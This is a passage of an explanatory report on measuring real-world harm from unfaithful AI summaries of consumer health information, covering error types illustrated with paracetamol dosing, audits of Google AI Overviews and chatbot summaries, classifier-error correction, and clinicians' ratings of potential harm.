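# Measuring real-world harm from unfaithful AI summaries of consumer health information

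## What counts as an unfaithful health summary, and how one could do harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write many of the health summaries that people read when they look up a symptom, a medicine or a test result. Some misstate their sources or leave out something the reader needed. A reader who relies on such a summary may take the wrong dose, stay at home with an illness that needs a doctor, or go to hospital unnecessarily. The error rate alone does not show how often this harm occurs. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* and found far more studies of accuracy than of injury.

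People encounter these summaries in several places. Google puts an AI Overview, an AI-written answer, above its search results, which reach 2.5 billion users a month according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer health questions in conversation, and about a third of US adults reported using AI for health information by March 2026. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds social media, where the chatbot Grok replies to posts on X and people who never asked a question read the replies. Developers are also building models that turn hospital notes into after-visit summaries, which patients take home or open in an online portal.

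### How a model produces a summary

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. To get a summary, a person or another program gives the model a document and an instruction to shorten it. The model then writes one word or part of a word at a time, based on the document, the instruction, what it has written so far and the patterns it learned in training. Those patterns let it explain a medical term that the document leaves unexplained, but they can also lead it to include a dose or diagnosis that did not come from the document. This process does not include comparing the finished sentence with the document, although some developers add a separate check afterwards.

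A search summary starts from a question rather than a supplied document. The search system retrieves pages that seem to match, then passes text from them to the model, which writes a single answer and usually links to some of the pages. This adds new ways to fail, since the system may retrieve a poor page, the model may merge advice meant for different patients, and a link may lead to a page that does not support the sentence beside it. *Does the Citation Matter?*, an audit of AI Overviews on health questions, therefore tests separately whether the sources are credible, whether the cited pages support the statements (known as grounding), and whether the answer is accurate.

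### Faithfulness and factuality

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, even if the source is wrong, and factual if it agrees with the best medical knowledge. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) explains that some researchers have treated the source itself as the standard of fact, which makes the two terms interchangeable. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for AI summaries, a summary that describes water as odourless is factual but unfaithful because the source passage claims that water has a smell.

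A summary can be faithful or unfaithful to its source, and true or false, which gives four cases. Suppose a page correctly gives the usual adult maximum for paracetamol (acetaminophen) as eight 500 mg tablets a day. A summary with the same figure is faithful and true, while one that changes it to ten is unfaithful and false. Now suppose a misprint on the page turns eight into eighteen. A summary that repeats eighteen is faithful but false, and an auditor who compares it only with the page will pass it. A summary that restores the correct eight is unfaithful but true, and the same auditor will mark it down.

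A wrong number in a health summary can do the same harm whether it came from the source page or the model. Headache specialists who commented on human and AI literature summaries for *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) similarly said that a good summary should not repeat a source's mistakes. Faithfulness alone is therefore not enough to make a summary safe, although it is usually easier to check than accuracy because the auditor has the source.

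Researchers disagree about whether a summary may include true statements that its source does not support. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to read 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries by four AI systems and by journalists. More than 70 per cent of the summaries contained material that the article did not support. Most of this material came from outside the article, and over 90 per cent of those additions were wrong. The systems were far weaker than today's, so these rates are out of date, but the disagreement continues. Maynez and colleagues argued that additions are acceptable when they are true and improve the summary, but acknowledged that the field had no consensus.

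A plain language summary, a short account of medical research or records for people without medical training, has to explain things that its source does not, which makes it hard to ban additions altogether. For *FACTPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore asked senior medical students to judge whether the additions in AI summaries of clinical trials were correct. Llama-2, one of the three models tested, correctly explained "third molars" as wisdom teeth. But when summarizing a study that tested whether the drug raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats, it wrote that the drug can help prevent diabetes from weakening bones. The labelling rules in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) make a similar distinction for after-visit summaries. They permit general advice, such as contacting a doctor if symptoms get worse,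 even when the hospital notes lack it, but count unsupported specifics, contradictions and wrong medical facts as errors.

Official sources can also give different dose limits for the same medicine. NHS 111 Wales' *Paracetamol for adults* gives eight 500 mg tablets, or 4 g, as the adult maximum in 24 hours. For one brand of 500 mg tablets sold in Ireland, HPRA's *Summary of Product Characteristics* (2025), the medicines regulator's approved text, sets the maximum at six tablets, or 3 g, for adults above 55 kg. A search answer could be fully supported by the Welsh page and still conflict with the licensed instructions for an Irish reader's tablets.

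### Seven kinds of error

Several research groups have listed the errors found in medical text. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) worked with physicians to develop error categories based on comparing an output with its input. These include fabricated claims, missing context, and overstated or understated urgency, severity or confidence. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) list 13 errors based on clinical correctness instead, with separate entries for wrong doses, wrong thresholds, and advice for one group of patients applied to everyone. For summaries that the public reads, the two lists reduce fairly well to seven kinds of error. The sentence below, which is invented but follows the advice of NHS 111 Wales, can be used to illustrate all seven.

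> For most adults, up to eight 500 mg tablets of paracetamol in 24 hours is unlikely to cause harm. Anyone who weighs under 50 kg or has liver disease may need a lower limit and should ask a pharmacist first. Anyone who takes too much should get medical advice at once, even if they feel well.

| Error | Wording in the summary | Change from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Most adults can take up to eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours. Ask a pharmacist first if you weigh under 50 kg or have liver disease." | Nothing about what to do after taking too much |
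| Added claim | "You can take a cold and flu remedy alongside the tablets." | The source has no such advice |
| Contradiction | "People with liver disease do not need a lower limit." | The reverse of the source |
| Changed number or unit | "Most adults can take up to eight 1 g tablets in 24 hours." | The maximum doubles from 4 g to 8 g |
| Lost condition | "Adults can take up to eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours." | The limit for most adults becomes a limit for all |
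| Overstated certainty | "For most adults, up to eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours cannot cause harm." | "Unlikely" becomes "cannot" |
| Changed urgency | "If you take too much, see a doctor if you start to feel ill." | Immediate advice becomes waiting for symptoms |

The categories overlap. A changed number also contradicts the source, and a lost condition is a form of omission. The table lists lost conditions separately because deleting a condition changes whom the advice is for. In the table's example of omission, a reader who has taken too much gets no guidance, whereas with the condition lost, a reader who weighs 43 kg gets dosing instructions meant for someone heavier.

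That instruction can be dangerous, even though an editor might have cut the same words to save space. The HSE's *Paracetamol dosing for adult patients under 50 kg*, a safety notice from Ireland's public health service, limits these patients to 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to four times a day. For a 34 kg person, that is about 500 mg a dose and 2 g a day, half of what the shortened sentence permits. BASL's *Paracetamol Position Statement* (2022), from the British liver specialists' association, sets a daily maximum of 2 g for people up to 40 kg and 3 g for those from 41 to 49 kg. Frimley ICB's *Paracetamol… is 1g four times a day suitable for all adults?* (2025), a bulletin from an NHS body in England, reports that patients under 50 kg have died after clinicians prescribed 1 g four times a day.

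A summary that changes how urgent the advice sounds can do harm by changing when readers seek care. According to the approved Irish product text, visible signs of liver damage appear two to four days after a paracetamol overdose. The antidote, N-acetylcysteine, can improve the outlook when given up to 36 hours after the overdose, so someone who waits to feel ill may get help too late for it. The added claim in the table can lead to an overdose in the first place, because many cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol and a reader who follows the advice can take too much even while counting tablets correctly.

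Some of these errors are also harder to find than others. A changed number is easy to see when the summary is compared with the source. An omission adds no false statement, so a checker who only looks for support in the source for each sentence of the summary will miss it. A lost condition is almost as hard to find, since "adults can take up to eight tablets" seems to match a source sentence that begins "for most adults". To find either error, the checker has to start from the source and ask whether the summary is missing anything a particular reader would have needed.

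### From error to injury

An error can injure someone only if they see the summary, take in the mistaken passage, believe it, and act on it without a check catching the mistake. Even then, the action may not cause an injury. Someone who weighs 43 kg might read the shortened paracetamol sentence and come to no harm, because two tablets cured the headache or the packet leaflet mentioned low weight. Because some readers drop out at each step, the share of readers who are injured can be much smaller than the share of summaries with errors.

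Research on medicine labels has long used a similar sequence. Sundar, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Age-Related Differences in Information Processing Behaviors When Viewing Prescription Drug Labels*, describe five stages: exposure, attention, encoding, comprehension and compliance. They tracked the eye movements of 32 adults who each handled five prescription vials bearing coloured warning stickers. The estimated chance of looking at a sticker was 92 per cent for people in their twenties and 54 per cent for those over 50. Participants later recognised 58 per cent of the stickers they had looked at and 15 per cent of the others. A comprehension test alone would have missed this inattention, because it makes people read the text first. Readers who skip an error in an AI summary are not harmed by it, but those who read a mistake in the first line and stop there will miss a caveat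 in the fourth paragraph that could have corrected it.

We cannot assume that readers check what they have read. *Do Pictograms on Medication Packages Cause People to Consult Package Inserts Less* reports an experiment in which only about a third of participants consulted the leaflet. Earlier studies found rates of 52 and 65 per cent, and part of the difference may come from asking people what they would do instead of observing them.

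Health literacy affects several of these steps. ODPHP's *Health Literacy in Healthy People 2030*, part of the US government's national health objectives, defines it as a person's ability to find, understand and use information and services to make health decisions for themselves or others. This includes handling numbers, such as working out that four 1 g tablets equal eight 500 mg tablets. The document also defines organisational health literacy as the degree to which organisations make those tasks possible for people, so a confusing summary can be a failure of its publisher as well as a difficulty for its reader. High literacy may not protect against misplaced belief, though. Baydili and colleagues describe a survey across four European countries in which health literacy had no significant association with trust in AI-generated health information.

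The sequence is a way of organising evidence, and nobody has shown that every injury follows it. Baydili and colleagues call the stages sequential but not necessarily mandatory. The studies in *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a systematic review, were consistent with a path from exposure through belief to action but did not establish it as a single causal route. Fear can harm a reader who believes a false warning, even if they do nothing about it.

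Each kind of study covers only one or two of the steps. Audits that compare summaries with their sources establish that an error exists, but they don't involve readers. Clinicians who rate how dangerous an answer is judge the last step and assume that a reader has passed through all the others. Comprehension tests measure what people understood, not how clear they found the text. Experiments with planted errors, which researchers insert on purpose, measure belief and sometimes stated intentions. Trials that ask lay people to choose a disposition (where to seek care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance) come closer to measuring action, though the choice is usually for an imaginary patient. Case reports start with an injury and work backwards, so they cannot show how many other people read the same advice and were unharmed.

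### Potential harm, observed harm and the baseline

Potential harm is a clinician's judgement of the injury an answer could cause if someone followed it. Observed harm is an injury, delay or wrong treatment that happened to a real person. Aali and colleagues measure potential harm with four risk levels, from no risk to errors likely to compromise patient safety unless someone corrects them. Farrow and colleagues also measure potential harm, but they count an error as clinically significant if it would change the diagnosis or treatment, because harm is hard to judge without a patient's full history.

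Paracetamol errors made without AI show how much potential harm can differ from observed harm. The HSE describes Jennifer, a 78-year-old nursing home resident who weighed 34 kg and received four 1 g doses in 24 hours, twice her limit. A blood marker of liver injury rose from 26 to 3,200 units. She spent seven days in hospital, four of them on the antidote, and her liver tests were normal a month after she left. This observed harm came from the same mistake as the lost condition in the table, because staff gave the standard adult dose to someone too light for it. Yet of 248 incidents involving paracetamol and patients under 50 kg that Irish health services logged from 2021 to 2025, 47 were near misses, 199 led to no injury or intervention, and two patients needed treatment. A clinician rating the error without knowing the outcome could reasonably call it severe every time.

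Those figures do not carry over directly to people reading at home. Pharmacists caught many of the Irish errors, often before anyone took a tablet, but no pharmacist checks search results. Hospitals also keep incident records, whereas DeVerna and colleagues point out that someone wrongly reassured about a symptom by a chatbot may never connect a delayed diagnosis with the conversation. A shortage of observed cases is therefore weak evidence of safety.

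Wrong reassurance and needless alarm are different harms, and a single error rate does not distinguish them. A system that sent everyone to hospital would never wrongly reassure anybody, but it would alarm many people needlessly. Farrow and colleagues give examples of both harms. One answer dismisses chest pain as rarely serious at the reader's age, and another sends a person with a tension headache to the emergency department for a possible stroke. Wrong reassurance can lead to death by delaying care. Needless alarm wastes time and money, causes worry, and can drive people away from treatment that would have helped. For example, a summary might frighten a pregnant woman off paracetamol, which NHS 111 Wales describes as the first-choice painkiller in pregnancy. *Defining Health Misinformation*, which analyses how researchers use the term, also treats anxiety and fear separately from delayed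 care and risky behaviour.

Either harm counts against a summary only to the extent that it exceeds the baseline, which is what would have happened if the reader had not seen the summary. Without one, people seldom read the full source carefully. On the NHS 111 Wales page, the key facts at the top give the maximum of eight tablets without mentioning body weight, and the advice for people under 50 kg comes further down. A reader who weighs 43 kg and stops after the key facts misses that advice even though no AI was involved. If readers under 50 kg are as likely to take the full dose after visiting the page as after reading an AI summary that omits the advice, the summary has caused no extra injuries, however bad the error looks in an audit. Even a flawed summary may help someone who would otherwise have guessed the dose, but it leaves someone worse off if they would have phoned a pharmacist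 and been asked about their weight.

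## Audits that check AI summaries against their sources

Because audits compare texts and involve no readers, auditors can check thousands of summaries at a time.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

Auditors first split the summary into claims small enough to be right or wrong on their own. They match each claim to the relevant part of the source, and a person or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) labels the claim as supported or unsupported by the source. If a classifier did the labeling, the auditors correct the total for its mistakes.

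Small rules at each step can greatly change an audit's result. *Does the Citation Matter?*, the audit of AI Overviews, counted each whole paragraph or bullet point as one "statement" because Google attaches its links to these units. The auditors checked the sentences with HallOumi, a public classifier that estimates the probability that a passage supports a sentence. Many cited pages were too long for HallOumi, so the auditors split each page into overlapping pieces. A sentence passed if at least one piece supported it with a probability of 50 per cent or more, and a statement passed if at least half of its factual sentences did.

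Under that last rule, a bullet point that gives the right dose in one sentence and the wrong daily maximum in the next would still pass. Another rule was strict: the auditors checked each statement only against the pages linked to it, so a statement failed even if a page linked two lines further down supported it.

Audits can also mistake paraphrases for invented facts. In *Prevalent knowledge omissions*, Chen and Wang (2026) used GPT-4 to list the medical facts in 100 research abstracts and in AI rewrites of them, then compared the lists. A second check showed that between 65 and 86 per cent of the facts that at first looked new in the rewrites restated something in the original. Without that check, they would have reported several times too many invented facts.

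### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

HallOumi passed 47.1 per cent of the statements that the auditors could check. To find out how often it was wrong, two people checked 100 statements against the cited pages. They judged that the pages supported 67 of the statements. HallOumi had passed 51 of those 67 (a sensitivity of 76.1 per cent) and rejected 30 of the 33 unsupported statements (a specificity of 90.9 per cent).

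Because HallOumi rejected good statements more often than it passed bad ones, 47.1 per cent is too low. Let p be the true share of supported statements, q the share that the classifier passes, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The classifier passes most of the supported statements and, by mistake, a few of the others:

> q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

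> p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)
>
> p = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 / 0.670 = 0.567

The corrected estimate is that the cited pages supported 56.7 per cent of the statements. As a check, if pages support 567 of 1,000 statements, HallOumi passes about 432 of those and wrongly passes about 39 of the other 433, for a total of 471.

The correction removes a bias but adds uncertainty. The raw figure is based on 12,175 statements and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 46.1 to 48.2 per cent. The corrected figure also depends on the 100 statements that people read, and its interval is 45.3 to 68.6 per cent. Specificity depends on the three unsupported statements that HallOumi labelled as supported. If there had been none, the corrected figure would be 62 per cent; with six, it would be 50 per cent. The formula also assumes that the human readers were right. Only one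 person judged each statement, so the audit did not measure how often two people would disagree.

Even a perfect correction fixes only the total, because it does not show which statements the classifier misjudged. Joseph and colleagues found this problem in 2024 when they tested automatic checkers on AI summaries of clinical trials. The checkers' average scores generally matched experts' views of which models were better, but their scores for individual summaries matched the experts' poorly. Such a checker can help a developer choose between two models, but it is much less useful to a patient who wants to know whether a particular summary is safe.

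### Google's AI Overviews on 3,611 health questions

The questions in *Does the Citation Matter?* came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The auditors sent them to Google with US settings between 16 and 18 September 2026, and Google returned an Overview for 96.4 per cent of them. The 3,474 Overviews with usable text contained 24,060 statements.

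| Statement | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Cited, and HallOumi found support | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| Cited, and HallOumi found no support | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Factual, with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Cited, but support unclear because a linked page was unreadable | 2,618 | 10.9% |
| Headings and conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |

The estimate of 56.7 per cent covers only the first two rows. If uncited factual statements are included, about 40 per cent of the 17,171 statements had a supporting link. On high-risk questions, 17.6 per cent of Overviews had no links at all, compared with 6.4 per cent on low-risk questions. The auditors assigned the risk levels themselves, based on the benchmark's themes.

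They then graded the Overviews for accuracy and completeness. The median question had 12 criteria, each worth between -10 and 10 points. For example, an answer might earn seven points for explaining that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose eight for advising a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Overviews earned 54.2 per cent of the available points for accuracy and 21.6 per cent for completeness. The completeness score was low partly because the physicians wrote their criteria for chatbot answers that were slightly longer than Overviews.

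For 2,065 Overviews, the criteria listed at least one specific claim to avoid because it was inaccurate or potentially harmful, and 22.2 per cent of these Overviews made such a claim. One example was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The rate was 13.0 per cent for emergencies and 35.4 per cent for questions that needed a detailed answer. The category includes inaccuracies that might hurt nobody, so these are not rates of dangerous answers. The Overviews that made such a claim, about 458, were 13 per cent of all those graded, but the criteria for graded Overviews outside the 2,065 listed no specific error to look for.

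The results depended heavily on whether the grader had a specific error to look for. For some questions, the grader also checked generally for factual errors, and 93.4 per cent of Overviews passed. But 28 per cent of those that passed made a claim that physicians had flagged for that question. An audit that uses only a general check can therefore miss serious errors and report too low an error rate.

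Overviews did better on urgency. Of 413 questions about emergencies, 94.9 per cent received an answer that referred the person to care with appropriate urgency, and about 21 did not.

The auditors used an AI model, GPT-4.1, for the grading. It agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another (.707 against .681, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that comparison used 34 general criteria that many questions share. Most of the audit's criteria, including the flagged claims behind the 22.2 per cent, each applied to only one question, and the model's level of agreement with physicians on those is unknown.

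The questions were also unlike ordinary searches. Half were longer than 31 words, and the longest had 899. When a conversation had several turns, the auditors combined the user's messages into a single search. They repeated the analysis on 1,714 single questions of 44 words or fewer. HallOumi passed 49.9 per cent of the cited statements instead of 47.1, and the combined score for accuracy and completeness barely changed, so length does not explain the poor results. The short questions still come from a benchmark, so they do not show how often Overviews fail on the most common searches.

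The audit also lacks a baseline for accuracy. The auditors compared the sources of the Overviews with Google's top five ordinary results, but they did not grade those results against the physicians' criteria. The audit therefore cannot show whether a reader who skipped the Overview and opened the first link would have found a better or worse answer.

### Why grounding did not predict accuracy

In this audit, Overviews that kept to their cited pages were no more accurate than those that did not. The correlation between the share of supported statements and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was .01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was also .01 for accuracy alone, and it was .06 for the combined score on the short questions. Overviews without links scored 40.4 per cent, and those with links scored 39.2 per cent.

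*Does the Citation Matter?* offers three possible reasons. The cited pages may themselves be outdated or contradict medical consensus, in which case keeping to them would not help. Gemini, the Google model that writes the Overviews, may rely mainly on what it learned in training. Or the system may write the answer first and then look for matching links.

Overviews with and without links scored similarly, which fits the second and third reasons, but the comparison is unfair because links were missing most often on high-risk questions. Those questions had the highest scores, largely because they include emergencies, where advice to get help earns many points. Choosing between the explanations would require having Gemini answer the same questions with and without access to web pages, which the auditors did not do.

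Measurement error can explain part of the result. Given the sensitivity and specificity found in the validation sample, HallOumi's mistakes would shrink a real correlation by up to about a third, and GPT-4.1's would shrink it further. Errors of this size could hide a weak relationship but are unlikely to reduce a strong correlation to .01.

A simpler explanation, which needs no assumption about how Gemini works, is that the two scores measure different failures. Missing content accounted for 89 per cent of the accuracy points that Overviews lost, and false statements for 11 per cent. HallOumi cannot detect omissions, so an Overview that leaves out a vital warning can still get full marks for grounding. An unsupported sentence can also be true, like the corrected misprint in the earlier paracetamol example. The audit's numbers support this explanation better than the other three.

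Readers are usually advised to check the links, and the auditors also recommend this. Checking can show whether a page supports a sentence in the summary, but it reveals a missing warning only if the page contains the warning and the reader reads far enough to find it.

### Baby care and pregnancy searches

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, took 1,037 questions about babies and pregnancy from a public log of Bing searches. They added 471 more by rewording 157 yes-or-no questions in three ways, asking in one version whether something is safe and in another whether it is unsafe. They searched Google for all 1,508 from a New York address on 8 and 9 April 2025, and AI Overviews appeared for 84 per cent.

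The researchers compared each Overview with the featured snippet, a passage that Google extracts from a web page and shows in its own box. They did not open the pages that the Overviews cited, so the audit measured consistency rather than faithfulness. Both the Overview and the snippet appeared for 322 searches, and they disagreed in 32.3 per cent of these. They directly contradicted each other in 1.8 per cent of the 322 searches, gave mismatched numbers in 18.7 per cent, and differed in other ways, such as a condition that only one of them mentioned, in 11.8 per cent.

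Many of the mismatches look harmless. One Overview said that most babies can start cereal at around six months, while the snippet said that a child can eat various foods, including infant cereal, by seven or eight months. A parent could follow either answer. Other mismatches involve real risks. One box described feta cheese as unsafe in pregnancy, while the other listed it among safe dairy foods. Feta made from unpasteurised milk can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage.

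The AI answer was sometimes the better of the two. In the feta example, the Overview gave the warning and the snippet called the cheese safe. On ice cream, the Overview specified pasteurised milk and no raw eggs, and the snippet had neither condition. On dummies (pacifiers), the Overview called sleeping with one generally safe, while the snippet included the condition that breastfed babies should wait until they are three or four weeks old and feeding well. A disagreement rate shows that readers meet conflicting advice, but it can't be used as an error rate for Overviews.

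Disagreement rose to 40.7 per cent when Hu and colleagues compared only the words that Google highlights, which may be all that a hurried reader takes in. The full text of one answer about brie in pregnancy was correct, but the highlight covered the description of the cheeses and not the instruction to avoid them.

The researchers also looked for safeguards, which they defined only as advice to consult a health professional. Such advice was missing from 89.4 per cent of Overviews and 92.8 per cent of snippets. About 9 per cent of Overviews called a consultation necessary or important, and another 2 per cent mentioned it as an option. The researchers acknowledge that no standard exists for when the advice is due, and an answer about how long baby acne lasts may not need it. Firm advice to see a professional was more common in answers to the reworded questions about safety, at 13 to 21 per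 cent depending on the wording, than in answers to the other questions, where it never exceeded 9 per cent. The audit did not measure how often the missing advice would have changed what a parent did.

The two audits of Google also seem to disagree about how credible the sources are. Hu and colleagues rated the most common websites and found that 17 per cent of the citations in Overviews went to low-credibility sites, such as social media and online shops, compared with 35 per cent of the ordinary results. *Does the Citation Matter?* found the ordinary results slightly better on four of six measures of credibility. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. Hu and colleagues used the whole page of results, where Reddit threads were common, while *Does the Citation Matter?* used only the top five and left out Reddit and Quora because the auditors could not retrieve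 the threads. So whether an Overview draws on better pages than readers would otherwise have seen depends on how far down the results they go.

### Broader conclusions than the research supports

A summary can get every number right and still misrepresent how far a finding applies. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten AI models. The sources were 200 abstracts, half of them from medical journals, and 100 full articles on clinical studies. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of the following:

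- described a whole category of people or things without saying how many
- put a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

A summary overgeneralised if its conclusion was broad and the original's was not.

In their dulaglutide example, the original conclusion was that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in this group. It omitted the doses, the time limit and the placebo comparison, and it mentioned safety, which the original conclusion did not. In the terms used here, the summary combines lost conditions, overstated certainty and an added claim.

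The count also includes much smaller changes. One DeepSeek summary was counted because it said that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers, where the original said "was associated". Few patients would decide differently because of the tense. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader conclusions were true, so their figures measure departures from the source rather than mistaken medical advice.

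The table gives the number of texts with a broad conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts, and the results when the researchers told the models not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

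Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for most models, and nearly doubled the odds of one across the whole experiment. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, so shortening a text does not inevitably lead to overgeneralising. All of these models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence of what a chatbot would write today, although the method would work just as well on newer models.

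This is one of the few audits with a human baseline. For the 100 full articles, the researchers collected summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The expert summaries were not statistically significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions, but the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in AI summaries as in expert summaries. Most of the public does not read digests for doctors, however. Newspaper stories and hospital press releases, whose writers have more reason to exaggerate, would be a fairer baseline for lay readers, but the experiment did not include them.

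### Simpler text and lost content

The changes that make a plain language summary easier to read can also make it less accurate. *FACTPICO*, by Joseph and colleagues, reports this trade-off in 345 summaries, rated from 1 to 4 on how well they conveyed a trial's participants, treatment, comparison, outcomes and results. Alpaca, an early open model, averaged 3.53, ahead of GPT-4 at 3.33 and Llama-2 at 3.00, mainly by deleting text and copying the rest. Its summaries were slightly harder to read than the abstracts, whereas GPT-4 and Llama-2 lowered the reading level by almost three school grades. False additions appeared in 7.0 per cent of Alpaca's summaries, 31.3 per cent of GPT-4's and 38.3 per cent of Llama-2's.

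Omissions also made summaries less informative. GPT-4 summarised a trial of whether personalised nutrition advice, including a gene test, led people to eat more healthily. Its summary left out that the comparison group had received general advice on healthy eating, so a reader could not tell what the gene test had failed to improve on.

These models are several generations old, and they differed in too many ways for their ranking to show that simplicity itself was the cause. Chen and Wang came closer to isolating the effect of simplicity by asking the same six models to rewrite the same abstracts at two reading levels. Every model omitted more of the original facts, by 6 to 13 per cent, when writing for middle-school readers than for postgraduates. Across all the tasks, the rewrites kept about half of the facts and added about 10 per cent. Even when the researchers asked for a longer text,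 the models dropped roughly a third of the facts or more. Instructions aimed at the most common losses made no significant difference.

The summaries omitted half the facts, but that figure does not measure how dangerous the omissions were. At least 40 per cent of them concerned the causes and mechanisms of disease, which a writer might reasonably cut to suit a 12-year-old's reading level. Chen and Wang did not examine which facts readers needed to make decisions. The omissions most likely to matter are facts about drugs (about 18 per cent of the omissions) and facts about complications and risk factors (about 24 per cent). GPT-4 extracted and compared the facts, and people checked samples, so these figures include some classifier error.

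Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) describes a test by researchers at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, using 50 medical reports based on cases from a Spanish society of family doctors. Accessibility experts wrote three plain versions of each report, and the team used these 150 texts to train and evaluate models from four families. All four families removed clinical details that patients need, invented or altered data, and wrote fragmented passages that were hard to follow. The announcement gives no error rates. The models had at most seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), so the result does not directly apply to the much larger models behind public chatbots.

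Specialists who checked simplified scan reports found fewer problems. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025) reported factual inaccuracies in 6 per cent of AI-simplified CT findings. In a study published in May 2026, two neuroradiologists found low rates of clinically relevant errors, according to MGRI Blog's *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy*.

The figures of 6 per cent and half differ partly because the audits counted different things. Chen and Wang counted every missing fact, the Munich figure covers findings that contained an inaccuracy, and the neuroradiologists focused on errors that matter for care. The texts also differed, since a scan report is about one patient and a research abstract includes much that no patient needs. To interpret an error rate for AI summaries, readers need to know what the auditors counted and who decided that it mattered.

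The original reports are not safe for everyone either. *Nuevas herramientas de IA para simplificar informes médicos*, an announcement by the Madrid university UC3M, reports that 46 per cent of Europeans have trouble understanding a medical document. These patients may misread the original or give up on it, so a simplified version with a missing detail could still leave them better informed. Comparing the two texts cannot show whether it does.

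### From counted errors to readers

Auditors usually count each question once, but people ask some questions far more often than others. If most errors are in answers to rare questions, few readers see them, while an error in one very common answer can reach more people than a hundred errors elsewhere. Auditors who collect the code of a results page without checking the display can also count errors that no one could have read. Hu and colleagues found 157 Overviews that were in the code but hidden from the user. These agreed with the featured snippet in only 31 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for visible Overviews.

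Evidence that people rely on search has to come from elsewhere. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 85 per cent of pregnant women had searched Google for information about pregnancy. More than 80 per cent said that what they found online had a medium to very high influence on their decisions, and 42 per cent had checked it with their doctors. These answers make it plausible that some errors affect decisions, but they concern online information in general and cannot be linked to any particular error.

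In one question in *Does the Citation Matter?*, a parent wanted to know whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared in none of its cited pages. Two people and HallOumi all classified the advice as unsupported. This method can't show whether a parent would have noticed the advice, believed it, or called the doctor anyway, because the question came from a benchmark rather than from someone waiting for an answer.

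## Clinicians' ratings of how dangerous AI answers are

An audit can find a missing warning, but judging how the omission could harm a patient takes medical knowledge, so researchers ask clinicians to rate potential harm. The clinicians mostly rate chatbot answers that have no single source text, so their ratings cover factuality and omissions rather than faithfulness.

### From an error to a severity score

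Two answers with the same number of errors can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 questions to four chatbots and had doctors judge the 888 answers. When asked what to do about a constipated child, GPT-4o suggested water or a little diluted fruit juice for a baby but didn't mention that infants under six months should not have water. When asked how to get pregnant with low fertility, Gemini listed lifestyle changes and treatments but left out ovulation tests and timed intercourse, which the reviewing doctor would have recommended first.

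| | Constipated child | Low fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in this count | 1 | 1 |
| What the answer left out | No water under six months | Ovulation tests and timed intercourse |
| Worst outcome | Death of an infant | Further delay in conceiving |

Draelos and colleagues listed the worst outcome that could follow from each answer, which is not necessarily the most likely one. For example, the parent of a three-year-old can safely follow the advice about water. A full risk score must therefore account for both how bad the injury would be and how many of the people who follow the answer would suffer it.

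In an invented example, 1,000 people follow each answer. The advice about water severely harms two babies, and the fertility answer mildly harms 100 people by delaying a pregnancy. If one severe harm counts as much as 24 mild ones, the totals are 48 for the water advice and 100 for the fertility answer, so the fertility answer looks worse. If a severe harm counts as much as 100 mild ones, the totals are 200 and 100, and the water advice looks worse. Doctors who rate a text have no data on how often injury would follow, and most studies score only how bad the injury would be.

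The weight of 24 comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which describes a benchmark, or standard set of test cases, for the safety of medical advice. Doctors rated each action an adviser might recommend from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed). The further a rating is from the midpoint, the more severe the error if the adviser gets that action wrong.

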